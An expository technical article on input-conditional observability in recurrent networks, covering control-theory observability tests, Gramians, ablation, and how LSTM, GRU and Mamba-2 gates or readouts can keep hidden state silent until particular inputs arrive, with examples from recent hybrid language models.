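# Input-conditional observability in recurrent networks: hidden state that reaches the output only after certain inputs

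## Hidden state, outputs and observability

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. In a language model, a step is one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In a purely recurrent network, an earlier input can influence a later output only through the hidden state. Some of the hidden state can have no visible effect on the output for a long time, then affect it strongly once a particular input arrives. Input-conditional observability is a name for this dependence on later inputs, though it is not a standard term. It adds a condition to "observability", a much older term from control theory, the mathematics of steering and monitoring systems that change over time.

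The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent design from 1997, is a textbook case. Each of its memory cells holds a number that changes as inputs arrive, and an output gate controls how much of that number reaches the rest of the network. The gate is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. The cell's output is the gate value times the tanh of the cell's content, where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, a cell can gather information over many steps while its gate stays near 0, and then "suddenly impact the network at a subsequent time step" when the gate jumps to near 1.

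In an invented example, one history of inputs leaves the value 2 in the cell and another leaves −2. With the output gate at 0.01, the two histories produce outputs about 0.02 apart. With the same cell values and the gate at 0.99, the outputs are about 1.9 apart. In the standard LSTM, the gates do not read the cell's content directly, so that content can reach the output only through the output gate.

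Authors define "hidden state" differently. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses it only for the gated output and calls the cell's content an internal state, whereas *StateX* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "hidden state" and "recurrent state" interchangeably for everything the network stores about its context. The broader usage suits this subject better because it includes the cell's content, which is what a closed gate hides.

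Shen and colleagues split each step of a recurrent layer into two operations. An update rule computes the new state from the old state and the current input. A query rule, or readout, then computes the layer's output from the new state and the same input. This output usually passes through further layers before the model prints words.

One can picture a state of n numbers as a point in n-dimensional space. A state direction is one axis of that space or a weighted combination of axes, such as "the first number minus the second". The definition includes combinations because a piece of information may well lie along a mixture of the numbers. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, point out that one can transform the coordinates of a linear recurrence with any invertible matrix, adjust the other matrices to match, and get exactly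 the same outputs from the same inputs. The individual numbers therefore have no special meaning.

### A recurrence with fixed matrices

The simplest recurrence in which one can ask what reaches the output has two lines:

h(k+1) = A h(k) + B x(k)

y(k) = C h(k)

Here h is the hidden state, x the input, y the output and k the step. The matrix A determines how the state evolves without input, B determines how inputs enter the state, and the readout C maps the state to the output. Many versions add a term D x(k) to the output, but it bypasses the state and doesn't affect what follows. A, B and C stay the same at every step, whatever the input.

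Chahine and colleagues give the classical definition: the system is observable if watching its inputs and outputs for some finite time is enough to work out the state it started in. A short derivation turns this into something one can compute. Run the system twice on the same inputs, from starting states that differ by a vector v. Both runs add the same input terms at every step, so those terms cancel when one subtracts one run from the other. After one step the two states differ by Av, after two steps by A²v, and so on. The outputs therefore differ by

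Cv, CAv, CA²v, …

and if every entry in this list is zero, no amount of watching can distinguish the two starting states. Control theorists stack the blocks C, CA, CA² and so on, up to CA to the power n−1, into one tall matrix, the observability matrix. Higher powers add nothing, because the Cayley–Hamilton theorem makes Aⁿ a weighted sum of the lower ones. The vectors that this matrix sends to zero form its null space, which in this setting has the name unobservable subspace. The system is observable when that subspace contains only the zero vector.

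In a two-dimensional example, the state is (h₁, h₂) and the readout C = (1, 0) passes on only h₁. At each step, A multiplies h₁ by 0.9 and h₂ by 0.8, with no exchange between them. The second entry is zero in both C = (1, 0) and CA = (0.9, 0), so the h₂ axis is the unobservable subspace. Inputs can change h₂, but those changes never reach the output.

If one entry of A is changed so that half of h₂ flows into h₁ at every step, CA becomes (0.9, 0.5), although the readout still gives h₂ zero weight. Adding one unit to h₂ then has no immediate effect on the output, but changes it by 0.5 one step later and by 0.85 the step after that. Whether a direction is silent therefore depends on how many steps are considered and cannot be determined from C alone, because the dynamics can move content from that direction into one the readout uses.

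A different choice of matrices shows why the weighted combinations matter. Suppose C = (1, 1), so that the output is the sum of the two coordinates, and each coordinate is multiplied by 0.9 at every step. Changing either coordinate alone changes the output, but raising h₁ by one and lowering h₂ by one leaves the output unchanged at that step and every later one. The direction (1, −1) is therefore unobservable, although neither axis is. Testing the coordinates one at a time would show that both affect the output, but would miss this direction, along which the state can hold information that never reaches the output.

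The input x does not appear anywhere in the observability matrix, and this is the feature of the classical theory that matters most for gated networks. It dropped out in the subtraction. With A and C fixed, a direction that is silent on one input sequence for n steps is silent on all of them, for good. There can be no unmasking input, that is, no later input that makes a silent direction affect the output. The converse holds too: a direction that shows up on one sequence shows up by exactly the same amount on every other. (Exactly the same amount may still be tiny. The test gives a yes or a no, and for degrees of visibility control theorists use a related matrix, the observability Gramian.)

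The LSTM cell breaks the assumption behind the cancellation, because its output gate acts as a part of C that changes with the input. Two runs can therefore produce the same outputs for a thousand steps and different outputs at the next. Chahine and colleagues make the same distinction for state-space models, the family of recurrent layers derived from the two equations above. Their main theory covers models with fixed matrices. Selective models, whose matrices depend on the input, belong to the wider class of time-varying systems, which they treat separately.

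Observability's counterpart is controllability, which means that inputs can steer the state from any value to any other in finite time. A direction can be controllable but unobservable. In the first example above, this is true of h₂ if the inputs write to it, because its value never affects the output.

### Ablation

In a small linear system, one can determine observability from the matrices. In a trained network, researchers more often intervene, usually by ablation. They remove or replace part of the network's internal activity, continue running the network, and see what changes in the output. The types of ablation differ in the replacement they use. Zero ablation sets the part to zero. This is easy, but the network may never produce zero there by itself, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual value rather than the lost information. Mean ablation uses the part's average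 over a sample of inputs, which keeps its typical level but removes whatever was specific to the current input. Resample ablation uses the value the part took on another input, which is realistic but may not fit with the rest of the state. In a recurrent network, the experimenter must also decide when to intervene (once or at every step) and how long to observe the output afterwards.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on small networks that combine a recurrent channel with an attention channel, which can look back at earlier tokens directly. The networks had to keep track of a changing address and then fetch the value stored there. Silencing either channel made performance collapse, but a linear decoder recovered the answer perfectly from the attention channel and almost not at all from the recurrent one, where it scored about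 0.004. This fits a division of labour in which the recurrent channel computes which address to read. The experiment shows that ablating a component and decoding from it can give quite different impressions of what it contributes, though it does not test whether a direction's visibility in the output depends on later inputs.

For the fixed linear recurrence, ablation is a sound test of whether a direction is unobservable. Replacing the content of an unobservable direction with zero, a mean or a resampled value leaves the output unchanged on every input. Conversely, if a replacement that differs from the original changes nothing over n steps, the direction is unobservable on every input, so testing one input sequence is enough. For the LSTM cell with a value of 2 and a gate at 0.01, however, zero ablation shifts the cell's output by only about 0.01, and a researcher who stopped measuring before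 the gate opened would wrongly conclude that the cell is nearly useless.

### Recurrent layers in current language models

LSTMs remain relevant here because some language models now use recurrent layers as well as attention, mostly to save memory. Ordinary attention caches entries for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text, while a recurrent layer keeps a state of constant size. But the recurrent layer must fit everything it retains from earlier tokens into that state, so most large models that use recurrence combine many recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers.

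NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family is one such line. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), its models consist mainly of Mamba-2 layers, a selective state-space design, interleaved with mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. The models also have a few self-attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model with this architecture, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters and 108 layers.

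Alibaba's Qwen team uses another recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that folds each token into a fixed-size matrix instead of storing the tokens separately. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.5* (February 2026), presents a 397-billion-parameter hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and gated attention. According to Qwen's model card, the model has 60 layers, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, or 45 recurrent layers and 15 attention layers in total. The speech generator in *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) starts from a smaller Qwen3.5 model and keeps its three-to-one pattern.

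The largest open example is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi (2026) announced in July that the model is built on Kimi Delta Attention. According to Kimi's model card, 69 of the 93 layers are of this kind and the other 24 use attention. The name makes the recurrence somewhat less obvious. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes the layer as a linear-attention mechanism with a fixed-size memory that it updates as it reads, whereas ordinary attention compares each new token with all the previous ones.

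Purely recurrent language models also exist, but they have performed less well. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with two recurrent models of the same size. On an average of mathematics benchmarks, the hybrid scores 55.1, against 33.7 for Falcon Mamba and 18.3 for xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM. The hybrid and Falcon Mamba were each trained on 6 trillion tokens, but xLSTM was trained on only 2 trillion, so its score is weaker evidence about the architecture.

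Chen and colleagues surveyed the published configurations of 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026. They counted 61 hybrids, and in the median hybrid about one layer in six was global attention. Not all the remaining layers are recurrent, since some are short convolutions or one of a few other substitutes. The survey also omits models whose developers have not published the layout, such as Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba had still not disclosed in July 2026.

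Shen and colleagues give the size of a Mamba-2 layer's state as the number of heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) times two further dimensions. The published figures for Nemotron 3 Ultra are 256, 64 and 128, so the state of each Mamba layer contains about 2.1 million numbers. That is too many axes to test by hand, even before considering their combinations.

A hybrid model stores information in both a recurrent state and an attention cache, which makes it harder to tell where a particular piece of information is held. If an early input changes the model's behaviour much later, the recurrent state may have carried the information forward, or an attention layer may have retrieved it from the cache. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid language models with either Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2, softmax attention (the ordinary kind) performs the retrieval, while linear attention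 helps determine what is retrieved. A recurrent state can therefore affect the output by influencing what the attention layers retrieve, even when it does not hold the answer itself.

None of these documents measures observability, and the classical test would not apply to their recurrent layers as it stands. In the equations that Shen and colleagues give for Mamba-2 and gated linear attention, the layer uses the current token to compute the vector that reads the state. The matrix C, which is constant in the fixed recurrence, therefore depends on the input, and a direction in the state that one token's vector misses may be read by the next token's vector.

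## Observability that depends on the input, defined

In a layer such as Mamba-2, the current token helps set how fast the state decays, what enters it and how the layer reads it. To allow for this, the three fixed matrices of the simple recurrence become functions of the input:

h(t) = A(u_t) h(t−1) + B(u_t) u_t

y(t) = C(u_t) h(t)

Here u_t is the input at step t (control theorists usually write u where the earlier equations had x). The layer updates the state, then reads the new state using the same input. The fixed recurrence above read the state before updating it, which only shifts the indices by one.

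The subtraction from the fixed case still works. Suppose two runs receive the same inputs after step t, but their states just after step t differ by δ. The terms with B are equal in both runs and cancel. One step later the states differ by A(u_{t+1})δ, two steps later by A(u_{t+2})A(u_{t+1})δ, and k steps later the outputs differ by

C(u_{t+k}) · A(u_{t+k}) ··· A(u_{t+1}) · δ

With fixed matrices, this reduces to CAᵏδ, which doesn't depend on the input. When the matrices depend on the input, the inputs no longer enter through B but still enter through A and C, so the same δ can have no effect after one continuation and a large effect after another.

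The formula is exact for a δ of any size as long as A, B and C depend only on the input. In an LSTM, the gates also depend on the previous output, so δ can alter the later matrices, and the formula holds only for small changes around one particular run. The formula also describes a single layer whose inputs stay the same. In a full language model, a changed output may change the next token the model generates, after which the two runs receive different inputs.

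### The Gramian along one input sequence

Write Φ_k for the product A(u_{t+k}) ··· A(u_{t+1}), which carries a state change k steps forward. The observability Gramian along the sequence u, over K steps, is

W(u) = Σ Φ_kᵀ C(u_{t+k})ᵀ C(u_{t+k}) Φ_k, summed over k = 1 to K.

For any δ, the number δᵀW(u)δ is the total squared change in the outputs over those K steps. A system with fixed matrices has one Gramian for a given K, whereas a gated system has one for each input sequence.

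A hypothetical layer with two coordinates shows the difference. Both coordinates shrink to 0.99 of their value at every step, whatever the token. Ordinary tokens have the readout C = (1, 0), so the output is the first coordinate. One token, the key, has C = (0, 1), so the output is the second. Suppose an earlier input stored a value of 1 in the second coordinate, and the next 49 tokens are ordinary. The stored value affects none of their outputs. If the key arrives at step 50, the output is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605.

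| The 50 tokens | Gramian entry, first coordinate | Gramian entry, second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary tokens | 31.2 | 0 |
| 49 ordinary tokens, then the key | 30.9 | 0.366 |
| 50 keys | 0 | 31.2 |

The entry 0.366 is the square of 0.605. The off-diagonal entries are all zero because no token reads both coordinates. The output also depends on when the key arrives. If the key arrives at step 500, the output is only about 0.007.

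A state direction δ is *silent along u*, over K steps, if W(u)δ = 0, which means that none of the K outputs changes. It is *silent for a set of inputs* if it is silent along every sequence in the set, and *silent for all inputs* if it is silent along every sequence the layer could receive. The second coordinate above is silent along 50 ordinary tokens and for the set of all sequences without the key, but not for all inputs.

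A hidden-state direction has input-conditional observability when it has no effect on the output for any input in some set but does affect the output for an input outside that set. This cannot happen when the network's matrices are the same for every input. In a gated network, adding a sequence to the set can shrink the subspace of directions that have no effect but cannot enlarge it, so a direction that has no effect on a thousand sequences may still affect the output on the next.

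Control theorists have most of this vocabulary for switched linear systems, in which a signal selects one of finitely many pairs of matrices A and C at each step. In *Learning stability of partially observed switched linear systems*, Wang, Jungers and colleagues (2023) stack the blocks C·A···A along one switching sequence into a path-dependent observability matrix. They call the sequence observable if this matrix has full rank, and the system pathwise observable if every sequence of some fixed length is observable. In the key-token layer, an ordinary token followed by the key is an observable sequence. The layer is not pathwise observable, because no number of ordinary tokens alone reveals the second coordinate. The paper is about judging the stability of physical machines from their outputs, but its definitions also apply to any layer whose matrices depend only on the current token.

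An unmasking input can consist of ordinary tokens in a particular order. Suppose the tokens P and Q both swap the state's two coordinates, after which P outputs the first coordinate and Q outputs the second. From the starting state (a, b), the sequence P P outputs b and then a, and Q Q outputs a and then b. The alternating sequence P Q P Q outputs b at every step, and a stays hidden until the same token appears twice in a row.

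This makes it risky to apply the fixed-matrix test to a selective model, as at least two works have done. *Observability conditions for neural state-space models* (Gracyk, 2025) writes Mamba with a constant readout C and derives training penalties that enforce observability. *Sparse Mamba* (2024) puts the matrices into a standard form that makes the classical test easy to apply. The test is sound for fixed matrices, but when the matrices depend on the input, testing each token's pair separately can give false passes and false failures. P and Q each pass, although alternating them hides a, while the ordinary token and the key each fail, although together they reveal the whole state.

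If the gates depend on the state, or the system is otherwise nonlinear, one can linearise around a particular run and compute the Gramian there. In *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, Islam and Bhadani (2026) do this in continuous time for a small network they trained to imitate an electrical circuit, using training data they generated at a constant input voltage. Their Gramians have full rank along the runs they tested. They caution that such a result holds only near that run, because two states far apart can still produce identical outputs. For Mamba-2, *GHOST* (2026) uses a substitute that takes less computation and keeps only the same-step part of the Gramian. In the key-token layer, that part is zero for the second coordinate at every step before the key.

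### Universal and singular inputs

Control theorists have known since the 1970s that observability can depend on the input. It never does in a linear system, as Gauthier (2009), in *Observability (deterministic systems) and realization theory*, notes, but it can in a nonlinear one, and bilinear systems are about the mildest kind in which this happens. They allow products between inputs and state variables. Sontag, Wang and Megretski, in *Input Classes for Identification of Bilinear Systems*, write one form as

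dx/dt = (A + uN)x + bu, y = cx,

where x is the state and u a single real number. The readout c is fixed, so the input affects visibility only by changing how the state moves.

In discrete steps, the key token fits this form if it moves content between coordinates instead of reading it. The readout stays at (1, 0) and the decay at 0.99, and N adds u times the second coordinate to the first, where u is 0 for ordinary tokens and 1 for the key. A value of 1 in the second coordinate doesn't affect the output until the key arrives. At step 50 the key adds the decayed value to the first coordinate, and the output is 0.99⁴⁹, or 0.611.

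*Nonlinear Observers for Locally Uniformly Observable Systems* (Hammouri and Farza, 2003) defines the standard terms. A system is observable if, for every two different initial states, some input makes their outputs differ. An input that does this for every pair of states is *universal*, and any other input is *singular*. If every input is universal, the system is uniformly observable. Observable linear systems always have this property, but observable nonlinear systems may have singular inputs. For the key-token layer, an input of 50 ordinary tokens is singular, and an input of 49 ordinary tokens followed by the key is universal.

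Observability here requires only that, for each pair of states, some input leads to different outputs. That input may be very unusual, so even in a formally observable system, a direction in the hidden state can have no effect on the output under any input anyone has tried.

Sontag and colleagues give a test for this weak property in bilinear systems that doesn't require trying any inputs. The test multiplies c by every product of up to n−1 factors drawn from A and N, then checks whether the resulting row vectors span the n-dimensional space. If they do, every direction affects the output for some input. In the two-coordinate example, c = (1, 0) and cN = (0, 1) already span the space. The test doesn't show which input would make a given direction affect the output, or how strongly.

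In 1977 Grasselli and Isidori showed that every observable bilinear system has a universal input, a single input that distinguishes all pairs of states. *Universal Inputs for Identifiability and Observability*, a set of slides by Sontag, Wang and Megretski (2008), summarises Grasselli and Isidori's idea as a shrinking sequence of subspaces. One can fill in the reasoning roughly as follows. For any input, the directions in the initial state that do not affect the output form a subspace. If this subspace contains a nonzero direction, the input will have moved that direction somewhere else in the state space by the time it ends. Because the system is observable, some further input makes the moved direction affect the output. Appending that input reduces the subspace by at least one dimension, so after at most n rounds, where n is the dimension of the state, only zero is left. The argument requires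 that the earlier inputs do not send the chosen direction to zero. This always holds in a continuous-time bilinear system, but can fail in discrete time.

*Single-input observability of continuous-time systems* (Sussmann, 1978) extended the result from bilinear systems to analytic systems, whose equations have convergent power series around every point. Equations built from sums, products, tanh and the sigmoid qualify, but equations with a sharp corner do not. Every analytic system has a universal input. Universality is also *generic* among inputs that are smooth functions of time, which means roughly that singular inputs are exceptional and that an arbitrarily small change can make one universal. The 2008 slides report a stronger result, that a generic smooth input distinguishes any two analytic systems whose behaviour differs at all, so one input could serve for the whole class.

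The bilinear version of the key-token layer is consistent with this. Over 50 steps with real-valued u, an input is singular only if u is zero at every step after the first. Those inputs form a line in a 50-dimensional space, and a random draw from any smooth distribution has probability zero of landing on it.

Typical inputs are not singular, but Brivadis, Gauthier and colleagues (2019) point out in *Avoiding observability singularities in output feedback bilinear systems* that a typical bilinear system with one input and one output has constant inputs that make it unobservable, however long they are applied. With two coordinates and a constant input u, the determinant of the observability matrix is a straight-line function of u, which normally crosses zero once.

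Extra outputs can help make a system observable. Balde and Jouan (1998), in *Genericity of observability of control-affine systems*, proved that with one input and at least two outputs, a typical system is observable under every input in certain large classes, such as polynomials of bounded degree. A network layer with thousands of outputs usually has thousands of inputs as well, so the theorem does not show that the layer is observable under every input.

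### Recurrent networks without gates

All this might suggest that only gates or selective readouts can make visibility depend on the input. In fact an ordinary recurrent network can do it too. Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks of the form

x⁺ = σ(Ax + Bu), y = Cx,

where x⁺ is the next state and σ is a squashing function that acts on each unit separately. They make two assumptions. Shifted and rescaled copies of σ must be linearly independent of one another, which holds for the sigmoid (and so for tanh, which is a rescaled sigmoid). And every row of B must be nonzero, with no two rows equal or opposite, so that the input pushes each unit differently.

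Under these assumptions, the network is observable if and only if it meets two conditions. First, A and C must not both send the same nonzero state to zero. Second, no group of units may feed only into itself and have only zero weights in C. The linear theory applies the second condition to every subspace, including those that mix units, while Albertini and Sontag need it only for subspaces spanned by coordinate axes. The network is therefore observable if A is invertible and every unit has some nonzero weight in C.

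In the earlier linear example, the output was the sum of two coordinates that decayed at the same rate, so the direction (1, −1) never affected it. In a nonlinear version, each unit multiplies its coordinate by 0.9, adds the input u with weight 1 for the first unit and 2 for the second, and applies tanh. If u stays at zero, the two values stay opposite, because tanh is symmetric about zero, and they still cancel in the output. If u = 1 at the next step, the input breaks this symmetry. The output is then 1.757 from the state (1, −1) and 1.726 from (0, 0), so this input makes the direction visible, by about 0.03.

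Albertini and Sontag also note that, when A is invertible, their condition is formally the same as that for a bilinear system whose transition matrices are A and the projections that keep one unit and discard the rest. The squashing function therefore has the same effect as a set of gates on whether the network is observable. Their counterexamples show that the assumptions matter. With B = 0, a network can rest at a nonzero state whose output is zero. That state cannot be distinguished from the zero state, even though the linear test on A and C classifies the network as observable. The theorem does not cover LSTMs or Mamba, whose gates multiply parts of the state, and it does not predict how large an effect will be.

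### Why state might stay silent anyway

If almost any input reveals the whole hidden state, as these theorems imply, why would a recurrent network ever hold state that a long stretch of text fails to reveal? At least four answers are possible, and some explain much more than others.

Sussmann's theorem is about smooth inputs in continuous time, which can be perturbed by arbitrarily small amounts, but tokens are discrete. In the key-token layer with a vocabulary of 50,000, a sequence of 50 tokens drawn uniformly at random contains the key with a probability of about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of sequences, the second coordinate doesn't affect the output. The key takes 50,000 tokens to appear on average, and by then the stored value has shrunk below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

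With discrete inputs, there may be no universal input. For example, a layer with readout (1, 1) might multiply its first coordinate by 1−u and its second by u, where u is the input. If u can be any real number, almost every pair of inputs reveals both coordinates. If the vocabulary contains only u = 0 and u = 1, the first token erases one coordinate before it can affect the output. The layer is still observable, because for any two different states at least one of the tokens tells them apart, but no single sequence does this for all pairs. Rules about which tokens may follow which further restrict the possible sequences. *Analysis of Discrete-Time Switched Linear Systems under Logic Dynamic Switchings* (2022) defines observability using only the switching sequences that a given logical network can generate.

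Discreteness explains why the genericity theorem does not apply to text, but not why a readout would be zero. Beyond the first layer, a recurrent layer receives real-valued vectors that vary with the context, so it probably reads out a slightly different combination of coordinates each time the same ordinary token appears. A readout of exactly zero would then be very unlikely.

Near-silence is much easier to produce than exact silence, because readouts can be small without being zero. If ordinary tokens in the key-token layer instead alternate between the readouts (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001), fifty of them become a universal input, and the Gramian has full rank. Yet a value of 1 in the second coordinate changes each output by at most 0.001, and its total squared effect is about 0.00003. Replacing the last token with the key raises the total squared effect to 0.366, nearly 12,000 times as much.

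Control theorists handle such cases with a condition stronger than full rank. *State Estimation for a Class of Linear Systems with Quadratic Output* (2020) requires that W exceed μ times the identity matrix for some positive μ, so that every direction of unit length has a total squared effect of at least μ. Inputs that meet this condition are called "persistently exciting". With μ = 0.01, the sequence with the key meets it, but the 50 ordinary tokens do not.

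A suitable μ depends on the scale of the state's coordinates. A readout of 0.001 is small only if the stored values are of ordinary size, and one can rescale the coordinates freely without changing any output. Comparing readouts of the same direction along two input sequences is safer because rescaling doesn't change their ratio, so the factor of 12,000 would be the same after any such rescaling.

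Limited precision is a weaker answer, because rounding blurs the stored value more than it hides it. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. An output of exactly 1 therefore stays at 1 when the second coordinate adds 0.001 to it. But an output just below a rounding boundary jumps to the next number, which would happen about one time in eight for outputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. Small effects are harder to detect in generated text, since a small shift in the scores seldom changes which token comes out. Numerical error can also make an unobservable system appear observable, because, as Gracyk notes, even a slight error can give a matrix full rank.

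The remaining explanation is the gap between "generic" and "likely in the data", which, combined with small readouts, seems to fit the puzzle best. As Sontag and colleagues explain, "generic" can mean that a set has probability one, or that it is open and dense, so that every point outside it has members of the set arbitrarily close by. An open and dense subset of the interval from 0 to 1 can have a total length below 0.01. Probability one refers to some smooth distribution over all possible inputs, and text does not follow such a distribution. If the key makes up one in a million tokens of ordinary text, a test on 10,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of including it, and the key must also arrive before the stored value has decayed.

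A large set of inputs that looks varied can fail to reveal a quantity if all the inputs share a feature. *Some Remarks on Input Choices for Biochemical Systems* gives an example in which a decay rate λ has no effect on the output under constant inputs at any level, but a single pulse can reveal it. The effect cancels under constant inputs only if two decay rates are exactly equal. If they are merely close, λ affects the output even under constant inputs. λ is a parameter, but one can treat an unknown parameter as a state that never changes.

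A controller that computes the input from an estimate of the state may also produce singular inputs, which make the state unobservable, while steering the system to its target. Brivadis and colleagues study this problem and prove that, for bilinear systems that meet certain conditions, small changes to the controller can usually prevent it.

Training may create a similar link between a recurrent network and its inputs. In Sussmann's theorem, the system is fixed and the input varies freely, whereas training adjusts the network's weights to a fixed distribution of text. Suppose the network stores a name that is useful only for answering a later question. Any trace of the name in earlier outputs is likely to add error, so training would tend to shrink the readout of the hidden-state direction that stores it on ordinary tokens. Common text would then be close to a singular input for the trained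 network, even though singular inputs are exceptional among all possible inputs. This argument is based on how training works, not on measurements, and it gives more reason to expect very small readouts than exact zeros.

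## How gates and selective readouts keep state silent

Training can shrink a readout only through the operations a layer provides, and recurrent designs differ in which ones they have. The LSTM has the simplest arrangement, with a single multiplier between its memory and the rest of the network. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out the version most common in the literature. Without its optional "peephole" connections, which come up below, each step computes

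i = σ(W_i x(t) + R_i h(t−1) + b_i)

f = σ(W_f x(t) + R_f h(t−1) + b_f)

o = σ(W_o x(t) + R_o h(t−1) + b_o)

g = tanh(W_g x(t) + R_g h(t−1) + b_g)

c(t) = f ⊙ c(t−1) + i ⊙ g

h(t) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t))

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two vectors, and the sigmoid σ turns a gate's pre-activation, which can be any number, into a multiplier between 0 and 1. The vector c holds the cell contents. The forget gate f sets how much old content stays, the input gate i sets how much of the new value g enters, and o is the output gate. Later layers and the gates at the next step receive h but not c.

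A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the output gate always leaks. At a pre-activation of −6, it still passes 0.25% of tanh(c). This is negligible for one cell, but the leaks can add up when information is spread over many cells. If 1,000 cells with equal content each pass 0.25% and the next layer adds them with equal weights, the total is 2.5 times what one fully open cell would contribute. If the signs are random, the total is closer to 8% of one open cell's contribution.

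The tanh can hide a cell's contents even when the output gate is fully open. Cells that have counted to 5 and 6 differ in output by only about 0.00008, because tanh is nearly flat there. If a later token sets the forget gate to 0.1, the contents shrink to 0.5 and 0.6, and the outputs then differ by 0.075, nearly a thousand times as much. Here the token exposes the difference through the forget gate, without changing the output gate. Greff and colleagues compared eight LSTM variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate and this output tanh were the most critical components for accuracy. They did not measure what the cells hid.

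Peepholes are direct connections from a cell to its gates. According to Greff and colleagues, Gers and Schmidhuber introduced them because a cell could otherwise influence the gates only through an open output gate, which made precise timing hard to learn. Ghojogh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, describe the connection as a possible leak of information from the memory. *Modeling the Mind* (2015) states that peepholes make the cell's state visible to outside units.

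In the equations, those outside units are only the cell's own gates, because the peephole weights form a vector that multiplies c entry by entry. A closed cell therefore stays hidden from its neighbours, but it can open its own gate. If the rest of the pre-activation is −6 and the peephole weight is 1, the gate passes 1.8% when the cell's content is 2 and 95% when it is 9. A cell that counts tokens would then affect the output at a certain count, without any special token. If *RUDDER* (2018) is right that peepholes help with time series but not with language, text models rarely need this mechanism.

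### The GRU has no output gate

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplification of the LSTM from 2014, merges the cell and the output into one vector h. In the form that Ghojogh and Ghodsi give, each step computes

r = σ(W_r h(t−1) + U_r x(t) + b_r)

z = σ(W_z h(t−1) + U_z x(t) + b_z)

h̃ = tanh(W_c (r ⊙ h(t−1)) + U_c x(t) + b_c)

h(t) = (1 − z) ⊙ h(t−1) + z ⊙ h̃

The update gate z mixes the old state with a candidate h̃, and the reset gate r controls how much of the old state enters that candidate. All of h passes ungated to the next layer and into r and z.

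A GRU unit can be silent only if the next layer gives it almost no weight or gates it off, and if the weights from the unit into the two gates are also close to zero. Under those conditions, the reset gate can control when the unit's value reaches the output. For example, suppose unit 2 holds 0.8 while ordinary tokens keep its reset and update gates near zero. A later token opens the reset gate of unit 2 and the update gate of unit 1, and the weight between the units is 1. Unit 1 then takes the value tanh(0.8), or 0.66, and passes it on. An LSTM can hide state by closing one gate, so hidden storage should be harder for a GRU to learn, though that is a guess from the equations.

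### What one Mamba-2 step reads

Mamba-2 hides state mainly by choosing a direction to read. *GHOST* writes the recurrence for one head as follows, apart from a term that bypasses the state:

H_t = ā_t H_{t−1} + x_t ⊗ B_t

y_t = H_t C_t

H_t is a table with P rows and N columns, typically 64 by 128. The vector x_t has P entries, one per row (or "channel"), and B_t and C_t have N entries each. The outer product x_t ⊗ B_t has x_t[p] times B_t[n] in row p, column n. The decay ā_t is one number between 0 and 1 for the whole head.

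That single number makes it possible to say exactly which directions are silent. For a change E to the state H_t, the general formula for the change in the output k steps later reduces to

(ā_{t+k} ··· ā_{t+1}) · E C_{t+k}

The decay factors are exponentials, so their product is always positive. This expression is therefore zero exactly when E C_{t+k} is zero, meaning every row of E is orthogonal to C_{t+k}. Over a stretch of steps, the silent directions of the readout y are exactly those orthogonal to every C in the stretch. This result follows from the two equations rather than from measurements of a trained model.

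With a state of dimension N = 128, one step reads one direction and leaves a 127-dimensional subspace unread. Each further step with a linearly independent readout vector C shrinks that subspace by one dimension, so after 128 such steps no direction is exactly silent. State can stay silent for longer only if the readout vectors stay within a smaller subspace. If they stay only close to one, the remaining directions affect the output weakly.

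Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced Mamba-2 with one B and one C shared by all heads. In their tests, this pattern performed better than the alternatives at equal parameter count and state size. Larger models often divide the heads into groups, each with its own B and C. Heads in a group read the same direction at each step, though their states can decay at different rates. In a Mamba layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra, each token's readout produces 16,384 numbers from the 2.1 million in the state.

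The algorithm that Dao and Gu use to train the model cuts a sequence into chunks and splits each chunk's output into a part due to the chunk's own inputs and a part due to the state that enters it. To compute the second part, it multiplies the incoming state by a stack of the chunk's C vectors, each scaled by the decay up to that point. This stack is the path-dependent observability matrix defined earlier, although Dao and Gu introduce it for speed. Their published code uses chunks of 64 tokens by default, so the stack has 64 rows. If the state has 128 dimensions, at least 64 independent directions of the incoming state cannot affect any output in the chunk.

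### The operations after the readout

If y_t does not change, nothing later in the model changes either, so orthogonality to C is sufficient for silence. It is not necessary, because the rest of the block can also hide changes that do reach y_t. The block multiplies y_t entry by entry by SiLU(z_t), where z_t comes from the block's input and SiLU(z) = zσ(z). It then normalises the result, applies a fixed output projection, and adds the residual, which is the sum of earlier blocks' outputs.

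| Pre-activation | Sigmoid | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | −0.0005 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | −0.015 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 5.99 |

The SiLU gate is exactly closed when its input is 0. At an input of −6, it lets through six times as much as a sigmoid gate, with the sign reversed. A closed gate hides an entire row of the state, whereas the readout C leaves out directions among the 128 columns.

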